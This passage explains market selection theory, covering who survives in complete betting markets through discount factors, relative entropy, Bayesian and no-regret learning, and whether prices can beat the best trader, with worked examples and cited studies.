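| Trader | Discount factor | Believed chance of rain | ln β | Relative entropy | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
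| Anna | 0.95 | 0.6 | −0.051 | 0 | −0.051 |
| Bruno | 0.98 | 0.5 | −0.020 | 0.020 | −0.040 |
| Emil | 0.99 | 0.4 | −0.010 | 0.081 | −0.091 |

Bruno wins, although Anna is more accurate and Emil is more patient. Anna cares less than Bruno about later dates, so she chooses to eat more of her bread early on. Because the market is complete, she can pay for it by selling Bruno her claims on the distant future. Bruno's beliefs cost him money on average, but less than he gains by being patient.

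Prices then come to reflect Bruno's beliefs. While Anna owns nearly everything, they imply a 0.6 chance of rain. Once Bruno does, a wet ticket and a dry ticket each cost 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.49 loaves, which implies a 0.5 chance of rain. The price stays wrong from then on, even though Anna always knew the true chance. Blume and Easley point out that prices can therefore be wrong in the long run either because no trader has correct beliefs or because a more patient trader has driven out those who do.

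The effect of patience depends on how often people bet, because the index compares the discount factor for one period with the information in one period's outcome. If there is only one bet a year, Anna and Bruno's discount factors are plausible, and Bruno's patience can easily outweigh his mistake. If they keep the same yearly discount factors but bet every day, Bruno gains only 0.031/365 ≈ 0.000085 a day from his patience and loses 0.020 a day through his forecasts, over 200 times as much. To win, he would have to forecast the chance of rain to within about 0.6 of a percentage point. Differences in patience therefore threaten accurate prices more in markets where outcomes are rare, such as bets on once-a-decade events, than in markets that settle every day.

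### When today's weather depends on yesterday's

The first-order condition holds for any beliefs and any true process, whether or not the days are independent. If two traders have the same discount factor, it becomes

uⱼ′(cⱼ(h)) / uᵢ′(cᵢ(h)) = (λᵢ/λⱼ) × (pᵢ(h)/pⱼ(h)).

Only the likelihood ratio changes over time. If it grows without limit, trader j vanishes, for the same reason as before. This version requires no averages or law of large numbers, and it also covers traders who learn. When discount factors differ, (βᵢ/βⱼ)ᵗ multiplies the likelihood ratio.

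Sometimes there is still a simple index. Suppose the weather tends to persist, so the chance of rain is 0.8 after a wet day and 0.3 after a dry one. In the long run 60% of days are wet. Blume and Easley show that for processes like this, where tomorrow's chances depend only on today's state, the index is

ln β − Σₛ πₛ D(p(·|s)‖q(·|s)),

where πₛ is the long-run share of days in state s, and p(·|s) and q(·|s) are the true and believed probabilities for the day after. In other words, the cost of a trader's beliefs is the relative entropy of their forecast after each kind of day, averaged over the days.

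Anna still forecasts a 0.6 chance of rain every day. She is right about the overall frequency of rain, but her average relative entropy is now 0.128. A new trader, Farah, forecasts a chance of 0.7 after a wet day and 0.3 after a dry one. Her beliefs wrongly imply that half of all days will be wet in the long run. But her average relative entropy is only about 0.015, so if she and Anna are equally patient, Anna vanishes. Being right on average therefore isn't enough to survive, because a trader's forecasts also have to respond to what has happened.

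### What Massari corrected

Massari (2013), in *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, showed with a counterexample that Theorem 8 of Blume and Easley's 2006 paper is false. The theorem extends the use of relative entropy to more complicated processes by adding it up day by day. It gives a condition that is meant to guarantee that a trader in a complete market vanishes, even when traders learn and have different discount factors.

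Massari (2017), in *Markets with heterogeneous beliefs*, traces the error to the use of expected losses. The relative entropy of a trader's forecast for a given day is an expected loss, calculated before that day's weather is known and given everything that has happened so far. Blume and Easley's condition compares the running totals of these losses. But wealth depends on the probabilities that traders gave to the weather that actually occurred, so a trader need not vanish even if their total exceeds another's by an amount that grows without limit.

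Massari's 2017 paper gives another counterexample. The true chance of rain is 1/2. One trader always forecasts 1/3 and another always forecasts 2/3, so they are equally wrong. A third trader, the follower, copies whichever of the two has the better record so far, as measured by likelihood, and forecasts 1/2 when they are tied. All three have logarithmic utility and the same discount factor.

The relative entropy of each fixed forecast is 0.059 a day. The follower's is the same on most days, but zero whenever there is a tie. Since ties keep happening, the follower's total falls below the other two by an amount that grows without limit. By Theorem 8, the follower should end up with everything.

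The follower vanishes. After a tie, the follower gives a probability of 1/2 to whatever happens next. One of the other two gave it 2/3 and becomes the new leader. This multiplies the ratio of the follower's likelihood to the leader's by (1/2)/(2/3) = 3/4. The follower then copies the leader until the next tie, so it cannot catch up. The same thing happens after every later tie, and the ties never stop. In 10,000 days there will be about 80 ties on average, and 80 ties reduce the follower's likelihood to about one ten-billionth of the leader's.

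Relative entropy doesn't capture this because it compares the follower with each rival separately, before the weather is known. On the day after a tie, the follower can expect to do better than the trader who forecasts 1/3 and better than the one who forecasts 2/3, but is certain to do worse than whichever of them turns out to be right. Sandroni's test, which compares average relative entropy per day, gives no prediction here because ties are so rare in the long run that all three traders have the same average.

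The mistake doesn't affect the survival index. Massari notes that Blume and Easley's condition can fail only when the gap between two traders' log-likelihoods grows more slowly than in proportion to time. When traders have fixed beliefs and different indexes, the gap grows in proportion to time, so the earlier proof still holds. The correction matters when the gap grows more slowly, as it does between some traders who learn at different speeds, and one then has to check the likelihoods themselves.

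Massari also found a condition that holds exactly when a trader vanishes. Let q(h) be the price, at the start, of one loaf to be delivered in history h. In a market, each side of the first-order condition equals this price, so

λᵢβᵢᵗpᵢ(h) = q(h)/uᵢ′(cᵢ(h)).

Adding this up over all traders gives

Σᵢ λᵢβᵢᵗpᵢ(h) = q(h) × Σᵢ 1/uᵢ′(cᵢ(h)).

The last sum always lies between two fixed positive numbers, because nobody can eat more than the total and somebody must eat at least an equal share of it. The price of a loaf in history h therefore never strays by more than a constant factor from the weighted sum of the traders' discounted beliefs, whatever their attitudes to risk. It follows that trader i vanishes if and only if

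βᵢᵗpᵢ(h) / Σⱼ βⱼᵗpⱼ(h)

tends to zero. With a common discount factor, this means that a trader survives only by keeping up with a Bayesian who started out giving some probability to every trader's beliefs. The follower fails this test. Neither of the other two traders beats the follower permanently, since the follower is ahead of each of them again and again. But one of them is always far ahead, and the prices the follower pays depend on both.

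## How fast are inaccurate traders driven out, and which learners last?

The survival index determines who wins in the long run, but not how long that takes. The time depends on how large the traders' errors are compared with the luck in each outcome, and it can be months or centuries. Traders may also learn in the meantime. Two learners can arrive at the same correct forecast and still end up with very different wealth, because neither gets back the money they lost while learning.

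### Skill against luck

Anna and Bruno again start with equal wealth, logarithmic utility and the same discount factor. Anna correctly puts the chance of rain at 0.6, while Bruno puts it at 0.5. A wet day adds ln 1.2 ≈ 0.182 to the logarithm of Anna's wealth relative to Bruno's, and a dry day subtracts 0.223. The average change is 0.020 a day. The standard deviation is (0.182 + 0.223) × √(0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.199, about ten times the average change, so the result on any one day depends much more on luck than on Anna's greater accuracy.

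Over n days, Anna's average gain grows in proportion to n, but the standard deviation grows only in proportion to √n. She is ahead with 95% probability once her average gain equals 1.645 standard deviations:

0.0201 × n = 1.645 × 0.199 × √n, so n ≈ 265.

This takes about nine months if they bet every day and 265 years if they bet once a year. If Anna started with only 1% of the wealth, she would need about 640 bets to be equally confident of being richer than Bruno.

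For small errors, the number of bets needed is roughly 5.4 divided by the relative entropy, which is proportional to the square of the error. If Bruno believed 0.59 instead of 0.5, Anna would need about 26,000 bets, or 71 years of daily betting. So the traders who last longest are those whose mistakes distort prices least.

Higher risk aversion slows the process further. If Anna and Bruno both have relative risk aversion γ, the first-order condition implies that the ratio of their consumption equals the likelihood ratio raised to the power 1/γ. Anna is ahead on the same days whatever γ is, but her lead is smaller when γ is higher. With typical luck, Bruno's share of consumption falls from 50% to 1% in about 230 days if γ is 1 and about 1,140 days if γ is 5.

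Luck can also sustain a group's total wealth for longer than it sustains the wealth of a typical member. De Long, Shleifer and two co-authors argued in 1991 that although each noise trader's share of wealth eventually falls, a lucky few grow rich fast enough to raise the group's share. Blume and Easley reply that this holds only if the number of traders is infinite. The gambler described earlier, who stakes 75% of their money every day on bets that win two thirds of the time, has expected wealth that grows by 25% a day, but their wealth typically shrinks by about 9% a day. Among a million such gamblers with separate bets, some win nearly every time at first, so the group's total keeps pace with the expectation for roughly two months. After that nobody is lucky enough, and the total eventually shrinks too, as it does in any finite group, though later in a larger one.

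### Why selection can take centuries

Traders get fresh evidence about the weather every day, but not about many of the facts that matter to investors. Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, modelled an economy in which some investors know the average rate of economic growth and others misjudge it. If everyone has the same preferences, those who misjudge it cannot survive in the limit. But when Yan calibrated the model, selection was "excessively slow".

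A rough calculation shows why. Suppose annual growth is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and an investor misjudges its average by 1 point. The relative entropy is then (1/3)²/2 ≈ 0.056 nats a year, and an accurate rival needs about 97 years to have a 95% chance of being ahead. With an error of half a point, the rival needs about 390 years. Trading more often barely shortens these times, because one day's growth has 1/365 of the year's trend but about 1/19 of its standard deviation. A year of daily figures therefore contains little more evidence about the average than the annual figure does.

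Pohl, Schmedders and Wilms (2016), in *Asset Pricing with Heterogeneous Agents and Long-Run Risk*, agree that the long run can be very long under the standard form of utility. They studied *recursive preferences* instead, which separate a person's attitude to risk from their willingness to move consumption between dates. In their model, investors disagree about how long changes in the growth rate last. Those who think the changes fade sooner quickly come to dominate, even if they are wrong and start with a very small share. This shift lowers the equity premium, the extra return on stocks over safe assets, by 2% within a century in the baseline calibration.

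### Evidence from prediction markets

Prediction markets are well suited to studying selection because their contracts are close to Arrow securities and each eventually has a known result. In *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, Crane and Strumpf (2026) analysed anonymised trades on Kalshi, a regulated American exchange. The trades run from 4 October 2024, when Kalshi could first list election contracts, to election day on 5 November. Traders who made more than 5,000 trades accounted for 79% of the volume and earned the highest returns of any group, while people who traded only once earned the lowest.

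Money therefore moved from casual traders to active ones, as Cootner's argument requires. But this may have been luck. In the main contract, the most active traders put 64% of their volume on Donald Trump, who won, while the single-trade users put 73% of theirs on Kamala Harris. Contracts on individual states depended partly on the same national swing, so they do not amount to dozens of independent bets, let alone 265.

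Kalshi's prices were also accurate too early for selection to explain their accuracy. Crane and Strumpf compare forecasts by the Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, where lower is better. In the national race, Kalshi and three other market-based forecasters with no cap on stakes scored between 0.166 and 0.185, and the three poll-based models scored between 0.241 and 0.252. That difference comes from one election and reflects only the markets' greater confidence in the winner. But Kalshi also beat the poll-based models in its first month in all seven battleground states and across nineteen Senate races. Traders had little time to build up winnings in that month, and 63% of the money arrived in the last five days. Crane and Strumpf argue that the prices were accurate because profit-seeking traders supplied most of the money. These traders brought much of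 it from outside the market, whereas in models of market selection traders can bet only what they have kept or won.

The amount of money bet affected accuracy. PredictIt, an exchange that limited each trader to $850 per contract, scored 0.219 in the national race, between the uncapped markets and the polls. In 24 House districts, where Kalshi opened contracts six days before the vote and attracted less than $250,000 in total, its score of 0.241 was worse than the 0.192 of FiveThirtyEight's polling model. These comparisons support the idea that prices give more weight to traders who bet more money. They don't show that accurate forecasters come to own more of the money, because Crane and Strumpf report each group's returns rather than its share of wealth over time. A direct test would follow the same traders, betting only their original stakes and winnings, through several hundred independent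 outcomes.

### Learners who include the truth

Bruno never changes his mind, even after losing money for 265 days, which is a strong assumption. Hugo instead updates by Bayes' rule, starting with a probability of one third on each of three models, in which the chance of rain is 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6. The probability he initially gave to any history is the average of its probabilities under the three models, so it is at least one third of the probability Anna gave it. If Hugo and Anna start with equal wealth, he therefore always has at least a third as much as she does, whatever the weather.

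Easley and colleagues use this argument to prove that a Bayesian with a finite list of models survives if the true model is on the list, even against someone who knew the truth from the start. While learning, Hugo falls behind Anna by at most ln 3 ≈ 1.1 nats in total. As he becomes sure of 0.6, his forecasts converge to hers, and the ratio of his wealth to hers settles at one third, the prior probability he gave to the truth. He ends up with 25% of their combined wealth.

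In one of their simulations, the true chance of a state was 0.7. One Bayesian trader gave equal prior probabilities to 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and another gave equal prior probabilities to those three values and 0.5. Both survived. By the same arithmetic, the traders' wealth settles in the ratio of their priors on the true value, 1/3 to 1/4, or about 57% and 43%. Considering one unnecessary model costs the second trader some wealth, but only early on.

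The guarantee depends on the learner giving the truth a positive probability. Ines considers every number between 0 and 1, with a *uniform prior* that treats them all alike, so she gives any single number a probability of zero. Suppose she bets on a fair coin against a rival who knows it is fair and starts with the same wealth. If half the tosses are heads, the rival has about 8 times her wealth after 100 tosses, 80 times after 10,000 and 800 times after a million. Ines vanishes, although after a million tosses her forecast is typically within about a twentieth of a percentage point of the truth.

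Her errors shrink, but too slowly for her total relative entropy to stay bounded. After t tosses, the average squared error of her estimate is about 1/(4t). The relative entropy of a forecast close to one half is about twice its squared error, so it is about 1/(2t) for the next toss. Summed over t tosses, this is about ½ ln t.

### The price of estimating more

The same sum applies to each unknown number that a trader has to estimate. Blume and Easley use a standard result from statistics for a Bayesian whose models form a smooth family with d unknown numbers, or *parameters*, and whose prior is also smooth. Let p(h) be the true probability of a history of t observations and pᵢ(h) the probability trader i gave it. Then

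ln[p(h)/pᵢ(h)] ≈ (d/2) ln(t/2π) + ½ ln det I(θ) − ln fᵢ(θ) + luck.

Here θ is the true values of the parameters, I(θ) is the *Fisher information*, which measures how sharply one observation distinguishes θ from nearby values, and fᵢ(θ) is the density of trader i's prior at θ. Only the first term keeps growing as t grows. The luck term is random, but its distribution converges.

Unlike Ines, Katya allows for each toss to depend on the last. She estimates one chance of heads after a head and another after a tail, with a uniform prior for each. Both traders' model families include the truth, and both traders learn it. But Katya's penalty is ln t, while Ines's is ½ ln t, so Ines's wealth relative to Katya's grows like √t and Katya vanishes. With balanced tosses, Ines is about 4 times as rich after 100 tosses, 40 times after 10,000 and 400 times after a million.

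The survival index does not capture this, because Katya's average extra loss per toss tends to zero, so she and Ines have the same index. As with Massari's follower, one has to compare the likelihoods themselves.

A simpler model helps only when it is right. Suppose each toss did depend on the last, with a 55% chance of heads after a head and 45% after a tail. Ines's estimate would settle on one half, and she would lose 0.005 nats per toss forever. Katya would typically overtake her after about 400 tosses, and the ratio of Katya's wealth to Ines's would then grow exponentially. A trader who cannot tell which case applies can split their prior probability equally between Ines's family of models and Katya's. By Hugo's argument, they will always have at least half of what the better of the two would have had with the same starting wealth.

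Traders who estimate the same number of parameters can live together. Jakob also considers every possible chance of heads, but he thinks middling values more likely. His prior is the distribution that statisticians call Beta(2,2), with density 6x(1 − x). After n tosses with k heads, the ratio of his likelihood to Ines's is

6(k + 1)(n − k + 1) / [(n + 2)(n + 3)].

This ratio is 1.38 after 10 tosses with 5 heads and 1.49 after 100 tosses with 50. In the long run it settles at 1.5, the density of Jakob's prior at one half divided by that of Ines's. If they start with equal wealth and are the only traders, Ines ends up with 40% of the wealth and Jakob with 60%. If the chance of heads were 0.9 instead, Jakob's prior density there would be 0.54 and Ines would end up richer. In both cases both traders survive and prices become accurate. But a learner's survival depends on who else is trading, and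 both would eventually lose their share of the wealth to a trader who knew the chance of heads.

### Regret and wealth

Bayesian learning starts from a list or family of models. Computer scientists have developed learning rules that don't, and judge them by *regret*. In a betting market, a trader's regret is how much more their log wealth would have grown under the best fixed division of the stake, chosen with hindsight. If 60 of 100 days are wet, the best fixed division is 60/40, so Anna has no regret and Bruno has a regret of 2.01 nats. If 55 days are wet, the best division is 55/45, and Anna's regret is 0.51 nats while Bruno's is 0.50.

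Easley and colleagues found a simple identity that connects regret with market selection. For two traders who start with equal wealth,

ln(wᵢ/wⱼ) = Rⱼ − Rᵢ,

where wᵢ is trader i's wealth and Rᵢ is their regret up to the same date. If their starting wealth differs, one adds the logarithm of the starting ratio. The identity holds because both traders' regret uses the same best division as its benchmark, so the benchmark cancels. It requires no averages and no assumption about where the outcomes come from.

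Easley and colleagues' theorem on survival follows directly. A trader vanishes if their regret exceeds some rival's by an amount that grows without limit, and survives if and only if their regret stays within a constant of every rival's. They define survival strictly, as keeping a share above some positive level, so a trader whose share keeps sinking towards zero and recovering neither survives nor vanishes.

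Even a trader who knows the true probabilities has some regret, because they cannot foresee chance outcomes. With S possible states, their expected regret tends to (S − 1)/2 nats, which is half a nat when the only states are wet and dry. Hugo's expected regret is at most ln 3 more than Anna's.

Computer scientists call a rule *no-regret* if its regret grows more slowly than time, so that its average regret per day tends to zero. Simple methods guarantee regret of at most about √T after T days, and better ones guarantee at most a multiple of ln T, even if an opponent chooses the outcomes. Both kinds meet the no-regret standard, but that may not be enough to survive in a market. Against Hugo, the wealth share of a trader whose regret grows like ½ ln T shrinks like 1/√T. A trader with logarithmic regret can also lose to another trader whose regret grows like a smaller multiple of ln T.

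Ines is an example of this. With particular settings, a standard no-regret algorithm called *exponential weights* makes the same bets as a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the possible probabilities. Her penalty of ½ ln t is the algorithm's regret when the tosses are independent. In return, she is guaranteed, unlike Hugo, that her regret will be at most about ln T whatever the outcomes are, even if there was never a fixed chance of heads.

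### Nearly right is not enough

If Hugo's list contains only 0.4 and 0.5, without 0.6, he will become sure of 0.5 and lose 0.020 nats a day for ever. Easley and colleagues prove that any Bayesian whose finite list omits the truth has regret proportional to time and vanishes against every no-regret learner. Having models on both sides of the truth does not help. A Bayesian who considers 0.5 and 0.7 could bet correctly by giving them equal weight, but Bayes' rule shifts the weight towards 0.5 because its relative entropy is slightly lower.

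Ruin can take a long time if one of the trader's models is close to the truth. Suppose the trader has settled on a forecast that misses the truth by ε. Their relative entropy is at least 2ε² per period. On average, they hold more than half of the wealth until their total relative entropy equals the regret their rival has built up while learning. The table gives approximate times from Easley and colleagues' equation, using the smallest possible relative entropy and equal starting wealth. The left-hand column shows the rival's regret relative to someone who knew the truth.

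| Rival's excess regret after t periods | Error of 10 points | Error of 1 point | Order of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nat, however large t is | 50 | 5,000 | 1/ε² |
| ln t | 280 | 55,000 | at most 1/ε³ |
| √t | 2,500 | 25 million | 1/ε⁴ |

Easley and colleagues simulated such a contest over a million periods, with a true probability of 0.7. The Bayesian's list was 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3. The rival's list was 0.7, 0.9 and 0.3, and it used UCB, a no-regret rule that keeps trying its options and favours those that have done well or that it has tried least. In the first 10,000 periods, the Bayesian held half of the wealth about half of the time, because the rival lost wealth by experimenting. In the second half of the run, the rival held almost all the wealth almost all the time. When they gave both traders the same list, with 0.7 on it, the Bayesian drove the UCB learner out.

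A correct list isn't enough either if the trader applies Bayes' rule carelessly. Easley and colleagues considered a learner who gives each new observation slightly too much or too little weight, by a fraction η, with equal probability. When the learner gives the observation too much weight, they give earlier evidence too little, and vice versa. The errors average zero but don't cancel, because one error in each direction multiplies the weight of old evidence by (1 − η)(1 + η) = 1 − η², which is less than one. With η = 0.1, old evidence typically loses half its weight every 138 observations. The learner therefore never settles on the true model, and their regret grows in proportion to time.

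The theorem does not give the size of this loss, which may hardly matter when errors are small. With η = 0.01, old evidence takes nearly 14,000 observations to lose half its weight, so the learner usually stays almost certain of the right model.

### Rules that hedge

Easley and colleagues propose two ways to make a Bayesian less fragile, one of them for a world that sometimes changes. Suppose the chance of rain is 3/4 for 2,000 days and then 1/4 for 1,000. A Bayesian who considers both values will have gathered about 1,100 nats of evidence for 3/4 by the change. The new weather removes only 0.55 nats a day, so they would need another 2,000 days to change their mind, and they lose money throughout the 1,000 days after the change.

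The remedy is to add 1/t² to every model's weight after the update on day t, then rescale the weights to sum to one. This keeps any model's weight from becoming vanishingly small. In the example, the 1/4 model's weight is at least about one in four million when the weather changes, and the trader needs only about a month to recover. In a stable world the additions do little harm, because the sum of 1/t² is finite and regret therefore stays bounded with high probability. With a fixed number of changes, regret grows like ln T. But the trader must still have every relevant model on their list.

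The other proposal is for a trader whose list of models may omit the true one. The trader bets as a Bayesian but also tracks how a no-regret rule would have done. If the Bayesian bets fall behind by more than a threshold, the trader switches permanently to the no-regret rule. The threshold grows slightly faster than √t, so that bad luck rarely causes an unnecessary switch. Easley and colleagues prove that if the true model is on the list, the probability of switching within T days is at most 1/T, and expected regret stays bounded. If the true model isn't on the list, regret grows at most slightly faster than √T.

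That limits average regret but does little to protect a trader's wealth. Suppose a trader has three equally weighted models, never puts less than 10% on any state, and plans for a million days. If the Bayesian bets fall behind the no-regret rule by 0.02 nats a day, the shortfall after a million days is 20,000 nats. The threshold by then is about 21,000 nats, so the trader would typically be ruined without ever switching.

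Splitting the money between the two rules at the start works better in this market. A trader who manages half of it by each rule, and never moves money between the halves, always has at least half the wealth they would have had using the better rule alone. Their regret is therefore at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats higher than the better rule's, and they survive against a trader who uses either rule alone.

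## What happens when nobody's model is correct?

If no trader knows the true probabilities, the one whose beliefs are closest to the truth, as measured by relative entropy, usually takes all the wealth, and prices stay wrong. Traders whose beliefs are equally far from the truth can all survive, but then prices never settle. In the long run, prices can be more accurate than anyone's own opinion only if some traders take the price into account when they bet. In the examples below, traders have logarithmic utility and the same discount factor unless stated otherwise, and the supply of bread is the same every day. Prices are scaled so that the prices of a wet ticket and a dry ticket add up to one.

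### When one trader is closest to the truth

Suppose the true chance of rain is 0.5. Lena believes it is 0.4, Marek believes it is 0.7, and they start with equal wealth. The price of a wet ticket therefore starts at 0.55, which is a better forecast than either trader's. Its relative entropy is 0.005, against 0.020 for Lena's belief and 0.087 for Marek's.

Lena gains on Marek by an average of 0.067 nats a day. If wet and dry days alternated, she would hold about two thirds of the wealth after ten days, and the price would be almost exactly 0.5. But wealth would keep moving to Lena, because her forecast is still better than Marek's. After 100 days she would have about 800 times Marek's wealth. The price would be 0.4 and would stay there, further from the truth than when trading began. Blume and Easley conclude that the long-run price in a market like this can be no more accurate than the fittest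 trader's forecast.

The trader with the lowest relative entropy is not always the one with the smallest error in percentage points. If the true chance of rain were 0.2, a trader who believed 0.32 would drive out one who believed 0.1, even though 0.1 is closer to the truth, because relative entropy rises steeply when a belief gives too little probability to something that happens fairly often.

A permanent error matters less when traders hold many different opinions. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) simulated 100 bettors who followed the Kelly rule. Each had a fixed belief about an event's probability, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the true probability was 0.5. Over 150 rounds the price stayed very close to the observed frequency of the event, although no bettor's belief changed. After 15 rounds with 10 successes,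 for example, the richest bettors were those who put the probability at about two thirds. The bettor closest to the truth must eventually hold all the wealth, but with 100 random beliefs that bettor is typically wrong by only about half a percentage point. In Massari's urn example, where the unskilled traders' forecasts cover every number between 0 and 1, prices become fully accurate. Lasting errors are therefore most serious when traders hold few distinct opinions or all share a bias.

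### When traders are equally wrong

Now replace Marek with Nora, who believes the chance of rain is 0.6. With a truth of 0.5, she and Lena both have a relative entropy of 0.020, so their survival indexes are the same. Each wet day multiplies Nora's wealth relative to Lena's by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each dry day divides it by 1.5. Therefore

ln(w_Nora/w_Lena) = ln 1.5 × (wet days − dry days).

This is a *random walk* without drift, meaning it moves by chance and is as likely to go up as down. After 100 days, the difference between the numbers of wet and dry days has a standard deviation of 10. A difference of 10 makes one trader 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58 times as rich as the other, and the chance that either trader leads by at least that much is about 37%. After 10,000 days, the standard deviation is 100, which corresponds to a wealth ratio of about 4 × 10¹⁷.

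Even a lead like that eventually disappears, because this kind of random walk is certain to return to zero and then go arbitrarily far in the other direction. Each trader therefore holds almost all the wealth infinitely often. Both survive, but they rarely have much wealth at the same time. The chance that each has more than 1% of the wealth is about 9% on day 10,000 and 0.9% on day one million. So the price is nearly always close to 0.4 or 0.6, and seldom close to the truth.

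One trader can also stay ahead for most of a very long period, as in Borel's coin-tossing game. The chance that either Lena or Nora leads for at least 90% of the time is about 41%, however long the period. *The Market Organism* states that the fraction of time each such trader holds nearly all the wealth tends to a positive limit. That can't be right for Lena and Nora, because the fraction of days on which Nora leads never converges. In their 2008 survey, Blume and Easley claim only that each trader's share comes arbitrarily close to one infinitely often.

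### Ties among many traders

With more traders and more possible states, the highest survival index no longer guarantees survival. Blume and Easley explain why by turning each trader's beliefs into a point in space. If there are S states, and trader i gives state s the probability qᵢₛ, the trader's *log-odds vector* is

loᵢ = ( ln(qᵢ₁/qᵢS), …, ln(qᵢ,S₋₁/qᵢS) ).

It has S − 1 coordinates, so when the only states are wet and dry, it is a single number, −0.405 for Lena and +0.405 for Nora.

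Let zₛ be the surplus of state s, meaning the number of times it has occurred minus the number expected from the true probabilities, and let z be the vector of the first S − 1 surpluses. For two traders with the same survival index and logarithmic utility,

ln(cᵢ/cⱼ) = z · (loᵢ − loⱼ) + a constant,

where cᵢ is trader i's consumption. Whoever lies furthest in the direction of z is therefore the richest, once z is large. Since z is a random walk without drift, it wanders in every direction, and a trader's fate depends on where their point lies among the others.

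An *extremal* trader is at a corner of the shape that the traders' points enclose, so in some range of directions this trader lies further out than everyone else. The walk repeatedly goes far out in those directions, and each time this trader owns nearly everything.

An *interior* trader is inside the shape, so another trader lies further out whichever way z points. An interior trader has a sizeable share only when z is close to zero, meaning that every state has occurred about as often as expected. A random walk in one or two dimensions keeps returning to its starting point, but in three or more dimensions it eventually stops returning. Interior traders therefore survive but are negligible when there are two or three states, since z then has one or two dimensions, and they vanish when there are four or more.

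A *boundary* trader lies on an edge or face between corners. With four states, such a trader survives, but their share never comes close to one.

If all traders have the same discount factor, the tied traders also have the same relative entropy. Points with equal relative entropy lie on a curved surface with no flat parts, so every tied trader is at a corner and survives. Interior traders can exist only when discount factors differ, and one of them may be the only trader who knows the truth.

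Suppose each day is sunny, cloudy, rainy or snowy, with a true probability of 1/4 each. Anna knows this and has a discount factor of 0.93. Each of her four rivals gives a different kind of weather a probability of 0.4 and the other three 0.2 each. The relative entropy of the truth with respect to each rival's beliefs is 0.050, but the rivals' higher discount factor, about 0.9775, exactly offsets this. If all five start with equal consumption, the rival who favours snow consumes 2^z times as much as Anna, where z is the number of snowy days so far minus the expected number. The same formula applies to the other three rivals, with z calculated for the weather each one favours.

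Since the four surpluses add up to zero, at least one rival always consumes at least as much as Anna. After 100 days, the most frequent weather has typically occurred on about 5 more days than expected, so the rival who favours it consumes about 32 times as much as she does. After 10,000 days, the excess is typically about 50 days and the ratio is about 10¹⁵. Anna's share is sizeable only when all four kinds of weather have been almost equally common, which happens on only finitely many days. She therefore vanishes, although her beliefs are correct and nobody has a higher survival index. Prices are also close to the truth on only finitely many days.

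If the tied traders' beliefs all lie on one side of the truth, prices are wrong even on average over time. Blume and Easley illustrate this with three states and three equally inaccurate traders. Prices stay within the triangle formed by the three beliefs, so if the truth lies outside the triangle, average prices can't equal it.

All these results depend on exact ties, which are coincidences. If the true chance of rain were 0.51 instead of 0.5, Nora would eventually drive Lena out. If Anna's discount factor were any higher, she would take everything from her four rivals. But a near tie can look like an exact one for a long time. At 0.51, it would take about 6,800 days, nearly 19 years, before Nora was 95% likely to be ahead.

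### Can a market be wiser than its best trader?

If every trader's forecasts ignore the price, prices cannot forecast better in the long run than the most accurate trader. The probability that prices give to a whole history is the average of the traders' probabilities for it, weighted by their starting wealth. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so prices never give a history a higher probability than the trader who forecast it best. Even when Lena and Nora both survive, the average relative entropy of the price is 0.020, the same as theirs.

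The same limit applies if traders adjust their forecasts to the price, but then the forecasts they bet on may be better than their private opinions. Many real bettors make such an adjustment, perhaps without meaning to, when they stake only a fraction of what the Kelly rule recommends. Suppose the price of a wet ticket is π and a bettor's belief q is higher. A Kelly bettor who can keep spare money as cash stakes (q − π)/(1 − π) of their wealth on rain. A bettor who stakes only a fraction α of that amount bets

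α(q − π)/(1 − π) = (q′ − π)/(1 − π), where q′ = αq + (1 − α)π.

Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that this is the full Kelly bet of someone who believes q′, a mixture of the bettor's opinion and the price. The mixture also makes sense as a Bayesian forecast. If a bettor thinks their own opinion rests on 10 observations and the price on 40, they should give their opinion a weight of 10/50 = 0.2. Some deference to a crowd is often wise. In ProbabilitySports, an online forecasting contest, the plain average of the forecasts beat 99.7% of the participants.

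Pietro Dindo and Massari modeled traders who form their beliefs in this way, using Lena and Marek's numbers as their main example. Suppose both traders give their own opinion a weight of 0.2 and the price a weight of 0.8. When Lena owns nearly everything, the price is about 0.4, and Marek bets as if the chance of rain were 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.46. That is closer to the truth than Lena's 0.4, so Marek gains on her. When Marek owns nearly everything, the price is about 0.7 and Lena bets as if the chance were 0.64, so she gains on him.

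So neither of them can take over. They are equally accurate when the price is 0.4875, because Lena then bets on 0.47 and Marek on 0.53. At that price she has about 71% of the wealth. Her share tends to fall when it is above that level and rise when it is below. The price keeps fluctuating, but it stays close enough to 0.5 to forecast better than either opinion alone. Small changes in the truth or in the traders' opinions would shift this balance but not destroy it.

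Two conditions are necessary for such an improvement. Some mixture of the traders' opinions must be more accurate than the best single opinion, so when there are two states, opinions must lie on both sides of the truth. At least one trader must also give the consensus some weight. Dindo and Massari show that it is sufficient if the trader with the best opinion and another trader both give the consensus some weight, and the second would bet more accurately than the first at the prices the first would set alone. Marek meets this condition if he gives his own opinion a weight below two thirds. With a weight of 0.9, he would bet as if the probability were 0.67 when the price was 0.4, and he would vanish.

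The market's accuracy also depends on how much weight the best trader gives the price. If Lena ignored the price and Marek gave it a weight of 0.8, both would survive, but the price would swing so widely that its average relative entropy would be 0.020, the same as Lena's. This follows from a general result in the same paper that any trader who survives is, on average, exactly as accurate as the market. Since Lena would always bet on 0.4, the market could be no more accurate on average than a constant forecast of 0.4.

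### How accurate prices become

Prices can become more accurate as traders give less weight to their own opinions. Dindo and Massari prove that if a group of traders has opinions on both sides of the truth, the average relative entropy of the market's forecasts tends to zero as the weights they give those opinions tend to zero, whatever anyone else in the market believes. They call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the consensus becomes accurate when enough people with varied opinions trust it. The weights can't all be exactly zero, since nothing would then determine the price.

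The disadvantage is that wealth moves more slowly. If Lena and Marek both give their own opinion a small weight α, a rough calculation puts the price typically about 10√α percentage points from the truth, and the price takes about 9/α days to close half of a gap. With α = 0.05, that is about 2 points and 170 days. With α = 0.001, it is about 0.3 of a point and 24 years.

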